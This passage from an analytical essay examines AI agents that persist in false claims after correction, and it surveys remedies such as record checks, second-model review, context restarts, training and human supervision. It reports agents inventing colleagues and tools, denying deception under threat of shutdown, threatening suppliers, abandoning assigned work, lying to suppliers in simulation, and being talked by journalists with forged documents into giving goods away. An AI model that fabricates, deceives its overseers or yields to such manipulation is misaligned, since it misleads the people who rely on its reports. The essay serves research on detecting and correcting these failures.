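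Microsoft did not dispute the screenshots, and Fortune (2023) reported that other users had also seen Bing fail basic questions about the current year. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, partly because long sessions confused the model. It then limited sessions to five exchanges and had users clear the context between them. The limit could have cut short the argument about the film, but it would not have prevented the false claim, which Bing made near the start of the published conversation.

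Google's Gemini 3 got into a similar argument in November 2025 but eventually accepted the correction. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, told the model it was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the date, told him he had been right about everything, and apologized.

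Gemini's behaviour fits the theory that a model discounts what the other party tells it. A user can forge an article or an image, but has much less control over what a search tool returns. Gemini changed its answer despite its earlier denials, which suggests that its own messages were not the main obstacle. Distrust does not fully explain this behaviour, since Gemini also claimed to see signs of forgery in genuine images. In a sale, a negotiator that did the same might reject a real stock list and give convincing reasons.

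A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, describes a milder case in which the older model, like the chair seller, admitted a mistake but kept the false claim. The model had said that some dates in 2025 were "far in the future". When the user asked what day it thought it was, it apologized for a complete error, then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

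### An invented colleague

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, on 31 March the agent invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no such person, the agent threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight, it claimed to have signed the contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When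 employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry goods, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

The episode ended with another false claim. The agent's notes described a meeting with security that never happened, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and stopped claiming to be human, without admitting an ordinary error. Its notes now contained another invented event that could mislead it later. Anthropic does not report whether it withdrew the claim about Sarah.

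The threat to change suppliers is the part most relevant to negotiation, because the agent responded to a correction with a bargaining move based on its false claim. The correction came from an Andon Labs employee, who should know who works there, and the agent had nothing obvious to lose by accepting it. The agent had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had told it that it was using email when it was really using Slack. But Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

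The agent also went back on a correction it had accepted. An employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff because they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. The correction concerned a poor policy rather than a false claim, and the agent may have forgotten it. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so the agent relied on notes, and a decision missing from those notes would have had no effect on later sales. Customers can't easily tell whether an agent has forgotten a correction or is ignoring it.

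Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes how the shop improved. The agent ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most useful changes. A second agent, the chief executive Seymour Cash, helped less and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The report mentions no repeat of the episode with Sarah, but it doesn't count false claims. Because the model, tools and instructions all changed, the report can't show which change would have prevented such an episode.

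In the second phase, the agents were willing to accept corrections but did not reliably check them. An employee asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead. When another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, Seymour Cash immediately cancelled the plan and apologized. But Claudius also believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. It ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job.

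### An invented purchasing tool

By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report* (2025) includes a conversation in which an agent running on GPT-5 defended one false claim through several challenges.

An employee named Axel asked the agent how it used Amazon. The agent had no script for this, but it described one that logged into the company's account, put an item in the cart and stopped before the final click. When Axel asked for more details, the agent supplied them. He wrote that he did not think the tool existed and asked whether the agent was lying. It denied any deception and said he could not see the script in the list of tools because it ran on a backend server. When he asked for the tool's name and inputs, the agent gave a name and five inputs. Axel warned that Andon Labs might replace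 the model or shut the system down, and asked whether the agent was absolutely sure. The agent replied that it would stop preparing carts "to avoid confusion", unless he re-enabled the process, and moved on to the next order.

This last reply sounds like a concession, but it still relies on the false claim, because the agent could not stop doing something it had never done. In its earlier replies, the agent had made its claim harder to disprove by saying the script was on a hidden server, so the tool's absence from the list no longer counted against the claim. Axel may also have encouraged the agent to invent more by asking about the tool's name as if the tool existed.

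Andon Labs thinks the episode looks more like intentional deception than a mistake, but acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart. It published GPT-5's messages in this conversation without the reasoning behind them. It published both for another case, in which a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, had invented a pricing team. When an employee asked for the team members' names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no names and should not fabricate real ones, but then made up four people. Without the reasoning, a reader might have taken the reply for a simple hallucination, unaware that the model had recognized the problem before answering.

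The same report provides some evidence that agents in these shops rarely cling to false claims after being corrected. Andon Labs writes that its agents sometimes give users false information, for example about special orders, but usually apologize and correct themselves when someone points it out. The company gives no figures, but it says it can read almost every customer conversation, so it may be able to count the corrections that worked and those that failed.

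### Runs that rarely recover

An agent can also get stuck on a false belief when nobody is arguing with it. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), nine models ran a simulated vending machine, generally five times each. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day and ordered goods by email from simulated suppliers. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

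Every model had runs that derailed, often in the same way. A supplier would confirm an order and give a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent would assume the goods had arrived and try to stock the machine, but the delivery might not come until later in the day. When the attempt failed, the agent would look for a deeper problem, although it only had to wait.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most profitable model on average, decided to close the business, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily fee continued, the model reported a financial crime to the FBI. The software repeatedly sent a standard message telling it to continue its mission. The model replied that the business was dead and did not resume work in the nearly 700 remaining messages. The standard message did not adequately challenge this claim, because it gave no reason to think the business was still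 open. The continuing fee was better evidence that it was open, but the model treated the fee as proof of theft.

Claude 3.5 Haiku derailed in a dispute with a supplier, a situation similar to a negotiation. It had paid for goods and checked its stock once, before they arrived. From then on it insisted that the supplier had never sent them, and emailed him every day. Its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second, and its demands reached $30,926.50, although the goods had cost $272.50. The agent was bargaining hard on the basis of a false claim, but it clung to that claim after being corrected only if the supplier had told it that the goods had arrived.

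Some runs did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and stopped doing useful work. More than 800 messages later, with no new evidence, it reread an email and noticed that the email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again, found the goods and made some sales.

The agents could read only the last 30,000 tokens of their history. After hundreds of messages about a dead business, Sonnet's context would have contained little else, which fits the theory that a model's own messages sustain a false claim. A full context does not explain the failures by itself, though. Across the nine models, the time until the context filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the time until sales stopped. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents did worse when they could read more of their history. But sales can stop long after a false belief takes hold,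 so the weak correlation does not rule out a link between the context and the original error.

Newer models do much better at running the business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes adversarial suppliers. In a 2026 competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Such results suggest that total collapse has become rarer in the best models, but a balance does not show how often an agent held on to a false claim. Observers must also rule out more deliberate dishonesty. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, so a false statement it repeats to a supplier may well be a bluff.

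### Talked into giving the stock away

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the reporter Joanna Stern looked after it. The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had threatened Andon Labs over Sarah, but this time it gave in to plainly false claims.

At first, with only a few people in its Slack channel, the agent kept strictly to its rules. The newspaper then let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, tried to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another journalist made up a company rule, told the agent it was breaking that rule, and said it had to stop charging for goods. The agent cut all prices to zero. It also approved buying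 a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash in charge, and for a while it refused price cuts. Long then produced a fake document about the company's legal status and fake minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's authority to approve decisions. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

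The same model rejected a true correction in one office and accepted false claims in another. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made its shop agents too generous, which could explain the free goods. That training does not explain the threat to Andon Labs, since the helpful response would have been to agree that Sarah did not exist. A model's willingness to lower its prices therefore does not reliably predict whether it will accept a correction about its stock.

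The amount of pressure also differed. If each of Long's messages had only a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 140 would succeed is

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰ ≈ 94%

An agent that resists almost every attempt to persuade it can still seem easy to persuade if people keep trying until one attempt works. Anthropic describes no comparable effort to convince its office agent about Sarah. The journalists were also trying to break the system, so their success is weak evidence of how it would have treated ordinary customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom agent may have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. Its change from strict to generous is consistent with that explanation, but the growing number of people pressing it for free goods could also explain the change.

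### What chatbots do when users hold them responsible

Erdal's (2025) master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examines disputes between users and ChatGPT in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. Erdal kept the English conversations that had at least six messages, no code blocks and little toxic language, which left 97,729. He then searched for users who objected to a factual error and objected again after the chatbot replied. He found 24 such conversations and analysed six of them message by message.

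Erdal describes four ways users responded to ChatGPT's errors: contradicting it, testing it with questions they already knew the answer to, suggesting a reason for the error and asking it to confirm, and complaining. He argues that conversational repair between people depends on the assumption that speakers can explain what they said if asked. Users made the same assumption about ChatGPT, and it responded as if it were true.

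A user asked ChatGPT about the asteroid Perdix, and it gave the asteroid's number as 11195. When the user asked whether it wasn't 8758, ChatGPT apologized and used the right number from then on. The user then asked why it had said 11195 and whether it had hallucinated. ChatGPT denied hallucinating, but its explanation changed from an error in the information provided to an error in processing it, and later to a possible mix-up of two pieces of information.

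In another conversation, a user twice told ChatGPT that its link to a page of laptop software was wrong. It replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked the link. Erdal calls this *performative accountability*. When a user treats the chatbot as responsible for an error, it writes an explanation like one a responsible person might give, but it has no memory of why it produced the error. He thinks these explanations are inevitably misleading. That may be too strong for newer models, given Lindsey's evidence that some can occasionally report on their own internal states. But a buyer who asks a seller model why it wrote "60" still has no good reason to trust the answer.

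A third user asked about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian case in which a patient won the right to refuse treatment. ChatGPT first described a woman whom doctors had sterilized without her consent. In a new conversation, it described a 17-year-old whose parents had refused blood transfusions for her. The user explained that the case was about the right to withdraw medical care. ChatGPT apologized, agreed, and wrote that Nancy B. was in a persistent vegetative state and that her husband wanted her feeding tube removed, although the real patient had made the decision herself. ChatGPT replaced each false story with another instead of clinging to it, much as a seller might go from 60 chairs to 55 and then to 50 when the number on the list is 40. This is a different fault from a derailment, though a buyer might find it just as frustrating.

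The 24 conversations can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. Erdal looked only for disputes that continued after the first objection, so he left out corrections that worked immediately. He found 19 of the 24 by searching for two apologies in a row, which would have missed a chatbot that argued like Bing and never apologized. All the conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and none of the six he analysed is a negotiation. A larger version of WildChat, released since then, has 4.8 million conversations and includes some newer models. Researchers could sample every factual correction in it, including those that worked the first time, and count how often the false claim came back.

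## Tests of remedies

Sondej proposed four remedies: making language models more robust, detecting failures, having human supervisors on call, and teaching models to be flexible so that they don't get stuck on one outcome. Researchers have since tested versions of three, mostly on quizzes, mathematics and code.

| Proposal | What researchers have tested | Tests on negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| More robust models | Restarts from a clean context, training in self-correction | Context wipes in the resource game |
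| Failure detection | Checks against records, review by the same or another model | CICERO's message filters, compulsory lookups in Anthropic's office shop |
| Human supervisors on call | Apparently nothing | None |
| Training for flexibility | Training to accept good persuasion and resist bad | None |

None of the tests on negotiators measured whether a false claim came back after the other party had disputed it.

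### Checking claims against a record

A seller that doesn't notice its error needs to check its claims against something other than its own messages. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes such a check for legal chatbots. A model extracts every factual statement from the chatbot's answer and uses the provided context to mark each one as true, false or unverifiable. It lists apologies separately because they state no facts. This check should set aside the apology in the chair seller's second offer and mark "60 chairs" as false.

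The checker in *MARCH* (2026) receives reference documents and a list of questions. It must state its evidence before each answer, and reply "Cannot answer" if the documents don't contain the information. If asked how many chairs there are, such a checker would look up the stock list and return 40. Software could then compare that number with the seller's draft. The seller's earlier messages could not mislead the checker if it never read them.

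The result depends on what the checker accepts as evidence. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, tells its judge to consult every available source, including what the user has said, before reporting a hallucination. This makes sense when a customer gives her own address. But if a buyer falsely insisted that there were 30 chairs, a judge that relied on her word could approve a seller's reply that agreed with her. A negotiator's checker should treat both parties' messages as claims and only the records as evidence.

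Broad checks can also block sensible messages. CICERO's filters caught most of the nonsense but rejected more than half of the sensible messages. Comparing one number with one record should cause fewer false alarms, but it works only for claims that the record covers. For example, a stock list doesn't show whether another customer has offered 35 euros a chair.

### Review by a second model

A different model may catch errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude reviewed them in the session where it had written them and in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them separately. The study ran 900 sessions in total.

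A review by Claude in a fresh session and a review by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

In Song's analysis, a fresh session alone raised F1, a score that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, from 27.1% to 28.6%, which was not a significant difference. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had argued that a model reviews its work better without the conversation that produced it. Song excluded one run from the later analysis because most of its supposed findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and could not verify the remaining records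 of Claude's reviews, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

A second model can also make the same mistake as the first or accept its account, as in the kettle episode. The reviewer of a sale should at least have the stock list, because with only the conversation it would have to choose between the buyer's word and the seller's.

### Why self-review is weaker

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise their answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a separate test, they used the known correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

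| Model and task | First answer correct | After two rounds of self-review | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Self-review lowered accuracy in all four cases. Huang, Chen and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct. The request to review an answer gave them no new facts, but it could push them towards a different answer. Stopping once the answer was right prevented the models from changing it to a wrong one, but it also gave them extra guesses, so the last column overstates what they could do on their own.

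Having copies of a model debate didn't solve the problem. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that produced nine responses over two rounds of debate got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 88.2% for taking the most common of nine independent answers.

Newer results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 openly available models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 for reading comprehension. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics by 25.5 points, but the model also changed 19.1% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. More forceful instructions to change answers added more harm than benefit.

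Zhang also trained classifiers to decide, based on a model's first answer, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. For another model on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang considers these results exploratory.

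Models have some ability to spot their mistakes. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on a task with objective answers. Yet one model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.1% after self-reflection. It reached 77.6% when an oracle with access to the right answers guided the revision. On a more subjective task, rating film reviews, models revised wrong answers at most 1.6 times as often as right ones.

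General instructions to be careful also do little. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this had no measurable effect on how often it gave up right answers or corrected wrong ones. A cue such as "Wait" helped much more in Tsui's tests, but many of the errors Tsui planted were easy to see.

The chair seller's error is also easy to see once the seller looks at the stock list. The question "Are you sure there are 60?" makes the seller judge its own claim, whereas the instruction "Copy the quantity from the stock list, then write the offer" gives it a specific record to check. Such an instruction would make self-review more like an external check, although the same model does both the writing and the checking.

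### Admitting the error

Few of these tests reward a model for admitting an error. They mostly score the final answer, so a model playing a seller would pass if it changed a false figure of 60 to the correct 40 without acknowledging the mistake.

The auditor in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) could help negotiators correct false claims. It reads a whole conversation, looks for the earliest hallucination, marks later errors that follow from it, and suggests a correction for each. In the chair sale, it could trace the offer of 1,700 euros back to the first "60 chairs". The seller could then write, "I wrongly offered 60 chairs. We have 40, and I withdraw both earlier offers." If the auditor cannot determine whether a statement is false, it must mark it as uncertain and propose no correction, which should reduce unnecessary retractions.

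### Restarting from a clean summary

Even after noticing an error, a model may keep following its earlier messages. A restart replaces the conversation with a short statement of the facts, and the model continues from there.

Laban and colleagues compared ways of repeating information that users had revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o scored 59.1 out of 100 without repetition, 65.3 when the user repeated everything so far at each turn, and 76.6 when the user recapped everything only at the end. It scored 90.9 when the user gave all the information in one opening message. The recap contained the same information as that message but left GPT-4o's earlier replies in the context, which probably explains much of the remaining 14-point gap.

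*ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) made restarts automatic. Its system measures the average entropy, or uncertainty, of each reply. If entropy rises sharply from one reply to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt, and a fresh copy of the model answers it. Across five models, average performance was 56.6% higher than in ordinary conversations. GPT-4o's score on database queries rose from 42.3 to 95.7.

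The timing of restarts seems to matter. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote software commands, 41 restarts triggered by entropy raised its accuracy by 12.5 points. Random restarts raised it by 4.5 points and fixed-interval restarts by 8.5, although both were more frequent. The comparison used only 50 questions per task.

However, a rise in entropy may be the wrong warning sign for stubborn derailment. Entropy would not rise if a seller repeated "60 chairs" with growing confidence, and Asvin G. and Lindsey found that chat models have lower entropy on their own answers than on other models' answers. A seller's system could instead restart when a claim conflicts with the stock list.

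Huang, Choshen and colleagues found errors carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%). In 39 of these, the model kept following an earlier reply despite a correction or new instruction from the user. The researchers retested 96 of the affected responses with the earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length, and the errors disappeared every time. This suggests that the content of the replies caused the errors, not just the length of the conversation. But some errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with its history intact.

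Deleting all earlier replies can also do harm. When Li and colleagues blanked them out, average scores rose for four of five models but fell by 14.9 points for DeepSeek V3.2. A negotiator would also lose its record of agreed terms, much as context wipes in the resource game erased a model's record of earlier rounds.

In tests by Huang, Choshen and colleagues, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full history, or better. But *MT-OSC* (2026) warns that summaries can omit essential details. They can also preserve the error. A seller that summarised its own messages might write "60 chairs available" and carry the false number into its new context.

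Checking the summary against the conversation would not catch a false claim that the seller made in that conversation. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) compares each remembered fact with the turn it came from, and revises or discards facts that the turn does not support. "60 chairs available" would pass this check because the seller did write it. The summary should take the quantity from the stock list and the terms from what both parties accepted. It should also record any retraction the seller still has to make to the buyer, because the seller can't admit to a false offer it has no record of.

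### Reinforcement learning for self-correction

Developers can also train a model to revise its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this method to teach Gemini 1.5 Flash to improve on its first attempt at a mathematics problem. Before the second attempt, they told the model that the first might contain an error, but not whether it did.

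Without this training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but taught the model to leave most answers unchanged. A model can earn a high score by answering well the first time and repeating that answer, without learning to correct mistakes. Training a seller only on the quality of its final offers could have a similar result.

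Kumar and colleagues used two stages to prevent this. They first trained the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's answers. They then trained both attempts and added a bonus for improvement, so that the total reward, apart from a penalty for straying from the original model, was

r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α were 2, being right twice would earn 2 points, correcting a wrong answer would earn 3, and changing a right answer to a wrong one would lose 1.

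After this training, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%, but it changed just about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, down from 30%. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving right answers alone.

A seller trained with this reward might also learn to make a false claim and then withdraw it, because with α above 1, making and correcting a mistake earns more than being right from the start. The mathematics model's first attempts improved despite this incentive, but developers would still need to score the seller's first offers separately.

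Later training methods address related problems. Chen and colleagues' training helped with divided conversations, but no user in those conversations disputed a false claim. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trained models to reason their way to truthful answers under pressure from users. Their truthfulness improved by 31.9% to 46.4%, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for prompts that told models to evaluate themselves. The paper also reports how often models accept valid corrections, which developers need to know to avoid making models stubborn when reducing sycophancy.

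### Training for good and bad persuasion

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) tested the training method that comes closest to Sondej's idea of flexibility. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, some accepting persuasion and some resisting it. They scored each reply on whether its answer was right and whether later answers in the resulting conversations were right. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases in which the model should accept persuasion and cases in which it should resist.

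They also trained versions on only one kind of case. The table shows average results over three training runs for Llama-3.1-70B. The last column is the discrimination score calculated from the other two columns, assuming that a model dropped any right answer it did not keep.

| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 16.0 |
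| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 7.9 |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | −35.6 |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 49.1 |

Training the model only to accept persuasion made it less stubborn but more sycophantic. In another test, it adopted misinformation in 85.8% of cases, up from 60.8%. Training it only to resist persuasion reduced that rate to 15.1% but made it reject most valid corrections. Some resist-only runs also taught the model to refuse to answer questions, which helps explain why it kept fewer correct answers than before.

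Balanced training made the two Llama models better at both keeping right answers and accepting right corrections. Mistral-7B kept 53.0% of its right answers, up from 25.3%, but accepted 59.2% of right corrections, down from 65.6%. So even balanced training can make a model slightly more stubborn while making it less sycophantic, though Mistral's results varied enough between runs that the drop in accepted corrections may be noise.

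The researchers also found that the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer mainly when it assigned the other answer a higher probability than its own. This works for trivia, where a model may assign the right answer a high probability once someone suggests it. But a seller can't work out from general knowledge whether a warehouse holds 40 or 60 chairs. Without access to the stock list, a seller trained this way might accept a plausible lie and reject a true claim that seems unlikely. Balanced training for negotiators would need to include disputes over private records, with buyers who gain from some of their false objections.

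Developers also need to choose the reward carefully. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in human feedback can teach models to value agreement over accuracy. Buyers might rate a seller as open-minded for accepting a count of 30 chairs when the list shows 40. Scoring the seller's final claims against the list would avoid that problem.

### Calling a human supervisor

A supervisor can correct errors that a model misses, but only if a detector flags the right negotiations. Suppose a company runs 10,000 negotiations, 1% of them derail, and its detector flags 90% of the derailed negotiations and 5% of the sound ones. The detector raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct, and it misses 10 derailments.

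At five minutes per alert, the supervisor spends about 49 hours on the 585 alerts, or 33 minutes for each derailment found. Buyers in the 495 negotiations flagged by mistake may also have to wait. A supervisor who finds that five out of six alerts are false may start to dismiss them without looking closely.

The result depends heavily on how often negotiations derail, which nobody has measured.

| Share that derail | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
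|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |

The 5% false-alarm rate must also apply to the whole negotiation. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of messages, independently of each other, a sound ten-message negotiation would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

Checkable claims make the supervisor's work easier. Suppose software checks the disputed claim in every alert against the company's records before contacting anyone, and confirms 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones. About 86 real and 50 false alerts would remain, so 63% of the remaining alerts would be real. The supervisor would spend about 11 hours on alerts instead of 49, but the system would miss four or five more derailments.

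If only half of the real alerts and half of the false ones concerned something in the records, the supervisor would still receive about 360 alerts, of which only 24% would be real. A person would still need to investigate claims that the records don't cover, such as those about a rival customer's offer.

The company could therefore require its negotiator to link every quantity, price and delivery date to a record. An alert in the chair sale would then show "60 chairs" beside the line in the record that lists 40, and the supervisor could resolve the discrepancy without reading the whole conversation.
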